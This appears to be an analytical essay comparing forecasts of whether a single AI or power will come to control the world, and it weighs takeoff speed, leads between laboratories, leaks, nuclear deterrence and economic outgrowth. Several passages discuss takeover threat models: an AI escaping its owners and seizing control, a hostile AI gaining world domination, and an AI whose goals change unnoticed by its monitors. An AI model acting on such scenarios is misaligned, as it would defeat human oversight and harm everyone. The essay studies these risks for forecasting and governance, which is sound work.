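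On the site Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik puts the chance that Earth will "eventually be controlled by a singleton of some sort" at 72%, in a list of what he says are mostly "quick intuitive guesses". He also gives a 25% chance that a full world government will develop before human-level AGI. If every such government counts as a singleton, those futures account for 25 of the 72 percentage points. The other 47 must come from the 75% of futures without an early world government, which implies that a singleton is about 63% likely in those futures. That 63% includes later world governments and converging values as well as rule by an AI.

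### One superintelligence ahead of every government

Anthis gives a 75% probability that one superintelligence outgrows every government before a second exists, which is the weaker test described earlier. Anthis raised the figure from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, giving as the reason both times that AGI now seemed closer. The median date for AGI on the same list moved from 2055 to 2048 in the first update and to 2036 in the second. It moved to 2032 in March 2026, but the 75% did not change. Anthis doesn't explain why an earlier AGI should favour a single leader.

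A related entry on the list is inconsistent. The main table gives a 77% chance of *less* than a year between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, but the change log lists 77% as the chance of *at least* a year, which Anthis lowered to 67% in March 2026. One of them probably has the wording reversed. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about how much a short takeoff contributes to the 75%.

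Anthis also gives a 70% chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint between the "soft" and "hard" positions defended in 2021. Even if all of the faster 30% of futures produced a single leader, the slower futures would have to supply the other 45 of the 75 percentage points, so at least 64% of them would need a single leader too. Bostrom expected several projects to go through a slow takeoff together. The two views are compatible only if many of Anthis's slower takeoffs are what Bostrom would call medium ones, or if one project can start a slow takeoff well before the others. Tomasik also gives a soft takeoff 70%, but his singleton claim has no deadline, so the singleton could form long after takeoff.

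Taken literally, Anthis's 75% includes the chance that superintelligence arrives at all, because the claim isn't conditional on its arrival. For someone who thought arrival 90% likely, 75% overall would mean about 83% given arrival. Anthis may have intended a conditional probability, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64% in a copy from December 2025, and an earlier copy shows the same price. The page lists 18 traders and 321 units of play money, so one determined user could probably move the price a long way. The price also isn't independent of Anthis's estimate, because Anthis helped clarify the criteria and was betting on yes. One trader suggested that several superintelligences might each excel in different fields. Anthis replied that a superintelligence has to be general, because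 otherwise the definition would need ad hoc exceptions to exclude today's AI.

### The Metaculus questions

On whether transformative AI will result in a singleton, Metaculus showed 50% when 54 people had forecast, with the middle half of forecasts running from 17% to 74%. The newest figure is 33%, from 59 people. Both figures are medians of users' forecasts that give recent ones more weight, as Metaculus' *FAQ* explains.

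The median fell 17 points to 33%, with only five more people taking part. When forecasts are this spread out, few lie near the middle, so a handful of new or revised ones can shift the median a lot. I would quote the 33%, but I wouldn't treat the drop as strong evidence that forecasters changed their minds.

Forecasters gave much lower numbers on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). The median has moved between 3% and 7%:

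| Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|
| 32 | 7% |
| 54 | 7% |
| 58 | 3% |
| 70 | 6% |

Metaculus also gave a mean of 14.1% when it had 32 forecasters. This was twice the median, so a minority of them must have thought dominance by one company far more likely than the rest did.

This question is from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series whose questions assume that AGI does not cause human extinction unless they state otherwise. The 6% therefore excludes a future in which an AI kills everyone and rules alone, which many people would consider the worst kind of singleton. It also excludes an AI run by a government.

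Those exclusions explain part of the difference between 6% and 33%. The two five-year periods also start at different points, one at AGI and the other when economic growth surges. If AGI comes years before growth surges, the company has less time to dominate. But if one AI system produced more than half of world output, a company would often own it, so a fivefold difference is still hard to justify. Different people may have answered the two questions.

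will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, asked about force instead of wealth. The median was 6%, from 59 forecasters. A company could be a military power without being supreme, so anyone who accepts the 6% should give a smaller probability to a company that rules the world with its own forces by then.

*Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* is the only Metaculus question of this kind with a fixed calendar date beyond 2050. The median was 6% with 145 forecasters, and Metaculus later showed 7% with 147. The title doesn't mention AI, and meeting the 80% threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for a singleton. A government could meet it and still face a nuclear-armed rival in the remaining fifth, and an AI could hold supreme power while leaving two hundred national governments in place.

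### Totalitarianism, sudden takeover and the reachable universe

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The estimate comes from his chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he quotes in a 2008 Econlib post. He calls it his unconditional probability and admits that it involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk "much lower", but restates Caplan's figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than his.

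If the yearly chance were constant, Caplan's 5% over a thousand years would mean about 1% over the next two centuries. This is compatible with Bostrom's "more likely than not" because Bostrom's definition includes outcomes that Caplan's excludes, such as a democratic world republic, a friendly machine or a dictatorship that fell after 300 years. No one could confirm Caplan's outcome by 2226, because a regime that formed that year would have to survive until 3226.

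Hanson's estimate is only for "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which a small team's AI improves so quickly that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy combined. When he described this scenario in 2017, he gave no figure but considered it much less likely than the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did. He had reportedly once put the probability at about 1% for an AI built by a very small group, excluding AI built by large companies or governments.

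The lower number comes from Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), where he calls the scenario implausible, at "much less than one percent probability overall". By then, he also required that the AI become an agent pursuing its own goals, that those goals change radically as it grows, and that owners who test and monitor it closely miss the change. His estimate excludes an AI that stayed obedient and took over the world for its owners, although that AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It also excludes a takeover that lasted twenty years. People who quote the figure as Hanson's probability of an AI singleton therefore apply it to far more scenarios than he did.

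A forum comment that gives "90%" against an AI singleton is even easier to misread. The commenter argued that an AI spread over interstellar distances would struggle to control its distant parts, and concluded that an AI singleton was "highly unlikely" to dominate our future light cone, the part of the universe we could ever reach or affect. The 90% is the commenter's confidence that such a singleton is highly unlikely, so it doesn't imply a 10% chance of one. The estimate also doesn't cover a singleton limited to Earth, where signals cross the planet in a fraction of a second.

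Another forum participant put the probability of a "unipolar takeoff" between 50% and 90%, but defined the term broadly. It would apply if one AI or a group of copies were far enough ahead of the others, or if the leading AIs had similar enough values to avoid any serious failure of cooperation. The second case could include rival laboratories' systems that happened to cooperate, which most forecasters would call multipolar.

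### The nearest thing to an expert survey

No expert survey appears to include a direct question about how likely a unipolar outcome is. The closest is an August 2020 survey on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which 75 of 135 invited researchers in AI safety and governance answered. They had to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and divide the probability between five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.

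The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate since entering the field. Respondents weren't confident in their answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

A respondent who thought an AI catastrophe 20% likely, and gave this scenario a 12% chance if one occurred, would put its overall probability at 2.4%. That figure does not cover all singletons, because conditioning on a catastrophe excludes every future in which a singleton turns out well, and the survey counted deliberate misuse by people separately.

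### The numbers side by side

| Source | Event | Number | Condition | Deadline | People | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2006 | A singleton of any kind | Over 50% | None | None | 1 | Growing political units, new technology, shared threats |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Several projects go through takeoff together | Highly unlikely, either way, or highly likely | Fast, medium or slow takeoff | None | 1 | Gaps between rivals in past technology races |
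| Tomasik | A singleton of any kind controls Earth | 72% | None | None | 1 | Intuition |
| Tomasik | Full world government | 25% | None | Before AGI | 1 | Intuition |
| Anthis | One superintelligence outgrows every government before a second exists | 75% | None stated | None | 1 | AGI seems closer |
| Manifold | Same as Anthis | 64% | None stated | 2300 | 18 | None listed |
| Metaculus | One AI system accounts for over half of world output | 33%, earlier 50% | Transformative AI | Five years after it | 59 | None listed |
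| Metaculus | One AI company dominates the world economy | 6%, earlier 3–7% | AGI without extinction | Five years after AGI | 70 | None listed |
| will_aldred | An AI company is a military power | 6% | AGI without extinction | Five years after AGI | 59 | None listed |
| Metaculus | One government has 80% of population and economy | 7%, earlier 6% | None | 2100 | 147 | None listed |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government lasting 1,000 years | 5% | None | Begins within 1,000 years | 1 | Admitted guesswork |
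| Hanson | Sudden takeover by one AI whose goals have changed | Much less than 1% | None | None | 1 | Needs too many unlikely assumptions |
| Forum commenter | An AI singleton is highly unlikely to dominate the reachable universe | 90% confident | None | None | 1 | Distant parts are hard to control |
| Forum participant | One AI far ahead, or leading AIs with similar values | 50–90% | None stated | None | 1 | None listed |
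| 2020 survey | One hostile AI gains the power to dominate the world | Median 10–12.5% | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | None | 75 | None listed |

### Which numbers can be compared

Anthis and the Manifold traders judged the same statement, so their estimates of 75% and 64% are directly comparable, though Anthis was also one of the traders. Bostrom and Tomasik answered nearly the same question, and they agree as far as Bostrom's wording allows. Successive medians on one Metaculus question are also comparable. Most other pairs of estimates differ in the event, the condition or the deadline, and usually in more than one of these.

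A person can't consistently give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. Anyone who accepts Tomasik's 72% for a singleton of any kind, ever, therefore can't give more than 72% to an AI singleton by 2226, though they could give much less. The rule doesn't apply across people, so Hanson's figure doesn't limit Anthis's.

No number in the table is a probability of an AI singleton by 2226. The individual writers were mostly thinking about where civilisation ends up, so the date hardly mattered to them. Prediction sites need questions that someone can settle, so their questions use a share of output or population instead of supremacy, and those involving AI usually cover a period of a few years.

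The Metaculus estimate of 33% is the closest to a singleton forecast, since it concerns one AI system and has a time limit. But the question would resolve as "no" if a system reached half of world output in the sixth year after transformative AI, or took a century to defeat its last rival. A two-century forecast needs a separate probability for these later routes to a singleton.

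## Judging whether the first superintelligence would outrun its rivals

The quickest route from superintelligence to a singleton is the one Bostrom described in 2014, in which one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it can stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom's case for expecting such a lead, which KatjaGrace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*, depends on how takeoff affects an ordinary one. In the past technology races he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts only days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts longer but keeps accelerating, a second project may start before the first has finished and still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence.

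Acceleration makes an enormous difference to this argument. Suppose two projects start six months apart and improve their software as in the earlier takeoff example, where the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. When the follower sets out, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the ratio depends almost entirely on q:

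| q | Time the leader needs for ten doublings | Leader's software quality compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 years | 36 times |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 26 years | 1.06 times |

The leader is six months ahead in every row, but its advantage becomes overwhelming only if each doubling is quicker than the last, and almost disappears if the doublings slow down.

Better software is still some way from world domination. Bostrom's argument has five parts, and different evidence bears on each:

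- the length of the lead
- the speed of takeoff
- how quickly the leader's methods leak to rivals
- how well intelligence converts into physical power
- whether the leader is willing to use its advantage

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a laboratory builds AI that makes research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival builds equally good AI six months later. In those six months, the leader makes 0.5 × 10 = 5 years of ordinary progress. The rival then speeds up too, so the gap stays at five years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly says that a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of AI development into one year.

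| Lead | Research at 2 times normal speed | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 8.3 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years |

METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 corresponds to the column for twice normal speed, where six months is worth only a year.

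Multiplying the leader's head start by its speed-up can exaggerate the lead. If the speed-up grows steadily from 1 to 10 times over the first six months, the leader is only 2.75 years ahead after those six months, and five years ahead only once the follower also reaches full speed. Leaks can also shrink the lead. If the rival can copy everything more than two months old, the lead falls to 20 months of ordinary progress. If AI speeds up work on algorithms but not the building of factories, the leader gains five years in algorithms and much less in factories.

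It is also unclear how many years ahead a project would need to be for its lead to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there may be no single level of AI that lets its owner dominate everyone with less advanced AI. For example, AI at level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) offers a benchmark, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910. A shorter gap was sometimes enough in one kind of fighting. At sea, for example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

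If research runs at ten times normal speed, a three-year lead is needed to gain a thirty-year advantage. A six-month lead would be enough only at sixty times normal speed. Kokotajlo equates six months with 15 to 150 years of progress, but the speed-ups of 10 to 100 that he assumes give only 5 to 50 years. The standard example of six months at tenfold speed gives five years, well short of his thirty-year benchmark. With a five-year advantage, a country with the weapons of 2026 would not obviously defeat a whole world armed with the weapons of 2021.

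### How a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Kokotajlo argued in his essay that one project could gain a decisive lead even without a fast takeoff. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. That estimate includes cases where the project never uses its advantage.

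Kokotajlo argues, against a common objection, that the leader can stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's published work as well as its own secrets. Suppose the world makes 100 innovations a year. The leader makes 10 and the runner-up 9, which they both keep secret, and everyone else publishes the other 81. After three years the leader can use 273 innovations, the runner-up 270, and everyone else 243.

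Its lead over the runner-up is only about 1%, though. Secrecy puts both projects ahead of the public but hardly separates them from each other. To get a larger gap between them, Kokotajlo needs to add a feedback effect, in which a project with more innovations finds new ones faster. His argument removes one objection to a decisive lead in a slow takeoff, but the size of the lead still depends on how strong the feedback is.

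The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects research to speed up much more than leaks do, because companies will still be made up of people using much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project does. He also thinks a project could fund itself with investors' money for about five years without selling its discoveries.

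The Soviet comparison probably makes AI secrets look easier to keep than they would be. Spies could pass on a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the material for a bomb. A stolen AI model is a file, and a thief with enough chips and skilled staff could start using it quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI may also help provide the skills a thief needs to run and improve the model.

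Rivals could instead pool their work against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as a project and might gain the decisive advantage. That is a fair reply if the question is whether a singleton will form, but the coalition would then run it instead of the original leader.

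### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about methods leaking to rivals on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" jump, in which one AI would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson objected to the claim that the jump would be local, while most other critics objected to its speed.

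Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson treated AI as the latest in a series of great accelerations in growth, after farming and industry. Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that grouping such different things almost decides the question in advance. He argued that an AI that improves AI gets a better brain, unlike an inventor who improves farming.

Hanson restated his case in 2014 on Overcoming Bias. He sees intelligence as the combined effect of thousands of separate mental skills, so a project would have to improve thousands of things to innovate better than the world. He compares someone who expects one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it alone. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. A project that isolates itself to protect its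 secrets also loses the income it would get by selling them.

Hanson's evidence comes from how other technologies developed. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told AI Impacts that research in every academic field builds up gradually when judged by citations, and that most innovation consists of many small steps. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he adds that sudden advances, advances that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. If each independently applied to one technology in ten, all three would apply to one in a thousand. But they may not be independent. AI that speeds up its own research could bring sudden gains in many abilities, and a project that expected such gains would have a strong reason to keep its work secret.

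Both men would agree that much depends on whether one AI project's improvements spread to its rivals. Yudkowsky makes this point in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not pass to chimpanzees. Lagging AI projects will catch up if they can import improvements as China did. Otherwise, a lead of seven days could grow until the leader can restrict all its competitors.

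Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be more like species, partly because their designs differed so much that they could not easily share what they had learned. He also thought large enough returns from self-improvement would outweigh everything else. In an extreme case, which he finds implausible, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and no rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds. But he conceded a point to Hanson. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their methods, which made him take an outcome with many competing AIs more seriously.

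The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed another reason to doubt that there will be a single winner: advanced AI may consist of many specialised services rather than one all-purpose agent. Yudkowsky had already criticised a similar picture in 2008. He thought skills such as biological research draw on so many general abilities that a system with only one of them would be like a world economy that could make only toasters. This view has held up well, since today's leading models use the same general abilities to write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Drexler's picture also doesn't exclude a single winner, because one company could own all the specialised services.

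Christiano quantified the economic objection in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump. Hanson and Christiano both had small teams in mind, and that part of their objection has held up poorly. A reader replied that a project need only overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so governments would probably seize a dominant firm's assets before it could seize theirs.

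### The gaps between developers in 2026

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the contest between the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, "too close to call". OpenAI led for about three years after releasing ChatGPT, but by early 2026 most insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. A lead that changes hands this easily is weak support for the idea that small advantages compound.

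The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the leading public models. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that a developer had distilled a competitor's model through ordinary customer access. They also cite Brundage and Werner's work on the diminishing returns to more computing power and data, which make it easier to catch up than to push ahead. They add that gains from better algorithms may not be limited in the same way.

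A leader could make distillation much harder by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose the income, and the model could still be stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They think moving up to level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

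Methods also spread without theft. Lyall reports in *State of AI in 2026* that the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka think that ideas travel quickly because researchers change employers and that designs have become more alike. This supports Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. But Lambert and Raschka add that computing power does not even out in the same way, so a company could have the same ideas as its rivals and still be far ahead.

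American companies' most durable lead over Chinese ones may be in computing power. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says China has abundant computing power for training a model like Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* points out that he also says Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better than the alternatives. Even after stealing a model, a rival with a tenth of the victim's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, so the theft would close the gap in quality but leave most of the gap in total research.

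All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released. When METR studied Anthropic, it found faster progress with unreleased models included, so the public record may understate how far the leaders are ahead of open-weight developers. The gap between the leaders is much harder to judge from that record, because each has models that the others can't test. If one laboratory were working at twice the normal pace and its closest rival at one and a half times, the gap would grow by six months of ordinary progress every year, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

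The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that leads between the best American laboratories are short, probably months rather than years. It is a weaker guide to whether leads would stay short once AI does most of the research.

### From better AI to physical power

Even a large lead in AI might not bring military control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected armies and doubt that AI will quickly bring dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robotics is progressing slowly, so a superintelligence might have excellent designs long before it had the factories to build them.

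People who expect faster conversion often point to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred men and better technology. Some commenters on KatjaGrace's post objected that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find human allies, so the need for them doesn't show that a small force can't win. The example is still a poor match for a contest between nuclear powers, since the Aztecs could not threaten to destroy Spain.

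Nuclear weapons raise the standard for a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overpower its rivals in other ways but they could still retaliate, from a "strategic monopoly", in which they could not. Only a strategic monopoly is enough for a singleton, and a defence that works most of the time would not provide one. If a rival had ten hidden launchers, and the leader had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would get through. Few governments would accept that risk of a nuclear strike on their own cities.

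A superintelligence might eventually find a reliable defence, a possibility Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously. But the defence would have to work the first time it was used in a real war, and the leader would need to trust it. Meanwhile, rivals would be improving their own forces, perhaps with AI only months behind. This is a strong reason to think a decisive advantage would take longer to achieve than superintelligence itself.

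### Would rivals wait?

Rivals that expect to lose the race may try to stop the leader. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that sees a competitor racing towards superintelligence has reason to fear that the competitor will lose control of its AI, or will keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Either fear gives the state a reason to sabotage the project, and possibly to attack its data centres if sabotage fails. If every government expects this, none may dare to try for a monopoly.

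They accept much of Bostrom's argument. They think an AI that improves itself quickly enough could give its owner an advantage lasting years or indefinitely, but they don't think rivals would let the AI get that far.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a standoff could last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually nobody would need a huge, visible data centre to build more advanced AI. If projects became good at resisting sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which a government might hesitate to carry out or launch by mistake. The standoff also works only if every important government believes in it. Hendrycks and colleagues say it is not meant to last for decades, so over two centuries sabotage is more likely to delay a winner than to prevent one, though a delay can still decide the outcome by giving rivals time to catch up.

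A faster takeoff gives rivals less time to interfere. They may need weeks to discover what a laboratory has built and agree on a response, so a takeoff that lasts days could be over before they act. If it lasts years, they have plenty of time to notice, steal, bargain or attack.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It didn't use this lead to take over the world or stop the Soviet Union from catching up. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive strikes.

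It is harder to say whether the United States *could* have ruled the world, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage. One of KatjaGrace's readers argued that the United States might have succeeded by attacking Soviet cities early and then quickly producing more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing vast territory and much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

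The closest historical case is the American lead in atomic weapons, which lasted four years and did not produce a singleton. A six-month lead in AI would be similar in size if research ran ten times as fast, since it would be worth five years at ordinary speed. By Laplace's rule, one failure in one trial would lower a probability of 50% to 33%, but a case this different from AI should probably count for less than a full trial. A superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, could help its owner invent the next weapon by speeding up all military research. An AI leader might also keep pulling ahead, whereas the American lead ended as soon as the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

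### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The American case shows that a government may decline to gamble, and one is unlikely to accept an equal chance of world domination and destruction. A machine might accept those odds if its goals made domination worth the risk. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

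Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a very fast takeoff makes people more likely to lose control of their AI, so the country that wins the race may not gain a decisive advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't lower the probability of a singleton as much as it lowers the country's chance of a decisive advantage. If one AI escapes its owners and takes control, that AI is a singleton even though the country has lost.

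Some people want their government to seek a decisive lead. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the "decisive economic and military advantage" that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". A company may instead prefer to sell its AI. Katja Grace suggests that it might supply many organisations with versions adapted to their own goals, which would spread its AI everywhere without the company ruling anyone.

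Kokotajlo describes a milder use of a decisive lead, in which the winning project declines to take over and instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. An authority strong enough to enforce such a ban might itself be a singleton, and a forecaster who asks only whether the leading project wants to rule would miss that outcome.

### Putting a number on this route

The five parts are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each its own probability and multiply them. A fast takeoff makes a given lead worth more and leaves less time for leaks and sabotage. It is better to estimate separately for each takeoff speed. The table uses Bostrom's three speeds with the 20%, 40% and 40% split used earlier. The other inputs are judgments based on the evidence above and assume that superintelligence arrives.

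| Takeoff | Chance of this speed | Chance of a decisive lead | Chance the leader, human or AI, uses it to form a singleton | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (minutes to days) | 20% | 60% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Moderate (months or years) | 40% | 25% | 60% | 6.0% |
| Slow (decades or centuries) | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Total | | | | 15.4% |

The 60% estimate for a fast takeoff allows for nuclear retaliation and the time needed to build things. The 25% estimate for a moderate takeoff is a little below Kokotajlo's because the top laboratories are so close together. If the split between takeoff speeds were 60%, 30% and 10%, the total would rise to about 30%. Takeoff speed therefore matters more than any other input here, and it is one of the hardest to measure in advance.

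Several findings would justify changing these inputs:

| Finding | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Software quality doubles faster each time, without extra chips | Raises it, by making a fast takeoff more likely |
| One laboratory's unreleased models stay more than a year ahead of its rivals' | Raises it |
| Leading laboratories become secure against the best-equipped states and stop selling access to their top models | Raises it |
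| Governments lose confidence that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike | Raises it |
| Rivals keep matching new methods within weeks, even when the inventor keeps them secret | Lowers it |
| Several countries gain similar amounts of computing power | Lowers it |
| Governments successfully inspect or halt a leading project | Lowers it, at least for as long as they can keep doing so |

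Evidence of an eighteen-month gap between the best unreleased models, for example, might raise the chance of a decisive lead in a moderate takeoff from 25% to 50%, which would raise the total from 15% to 21%. If rivals kept matching secret methods within weeks and the 25% fell to 10%, the total would fall to about 12%. This drop is small because more than half of the original 15% comes from fast takeoffs, in which rivals only a few weeks behind could still be too late.

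## Judging slower routes to a singleton

The 15% estimate above covers only a sudden lead. If superintelligence arrives in the 2040s and no singleton forms early, almost two centuries remain before 2226. In that time one economy could outgrow the rest, rivals could accept a common authority, people could gradually hand decisions over to AI, or a small group could capture a powerful state and expand. These routes would have longer to work than a sudden lead, although rivals would also have more time to notice and resist.

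### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth accelerate, because a country could use its output to make chips and robots, whose labour would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

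A simple equation for accelerating growth is y′ = y², in which an economy's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size y. An economy that starts at size y₀ has size y₀/(1 − y₀t) at time t. Suppose one starts at 1 and another at 0.9:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 68% |
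| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 99% |

Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one always 0.11 units of time behind. That delay creates only a small gap in size while growth is slow, but an enormous one when growth is fast. Davidson gives an example in years in a footnote to the Forethought essay. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, or a 128-fold gap.

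The equation makes the larger economy infinite at time 1, which is impossible. Its growth runs into physical limits instead, and the smaller economy catches up 0.11 time units later. The leader's dominance is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to secure something lasting.

Trade affects which countries could outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

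He thinks AI could lift one country past that point, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share of 25% can't rise eightfold, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That takes it from 1:3 to 8:3 and gives the United States a little over 70%. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a tiny share and never came near half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc would have a much easier start.

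Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its earlier output in about nineteen months, and its share of the world economy would not have fallen.

### Why copying is the main obstacle

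Davidson is least sure about copying. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories abroad, such as those in Germany, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects many of the first advanced robots to be built abroad, where they would build the next generation. To stop this, a government would have to block very profitable sales. He thinks this is most likely to be done by an American-led bloc that extends today's limits on chip exports, or by a small group that has seized power in the leading country.

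Some readers thought Davidson had made copying look too easy, because people copy at human speed however fast the leader's AI works. Davidson replied that rivals would have AI to help them copy. The readers were assuming that only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson was assuming that other countries had something nearly as good. The short gaps between laboratories in 2026 favour Davidson's assumption, although a six-month gap could still be too large for rivals to close if progress were 100 times as fast.

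He also pointed out that existing companies could bargain for a large share of the gains. The Dutch firm ASML makes chip-printing machines that nobody else can match, and it could wait a few months and make a deal with the leader's rival instead. Governments could tax any production on their territory, whoever owned it.

Another critic objected that a huge economy doesn't let a country control others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to disarm its rivals, which is more plausible by 2226 than by 2040.

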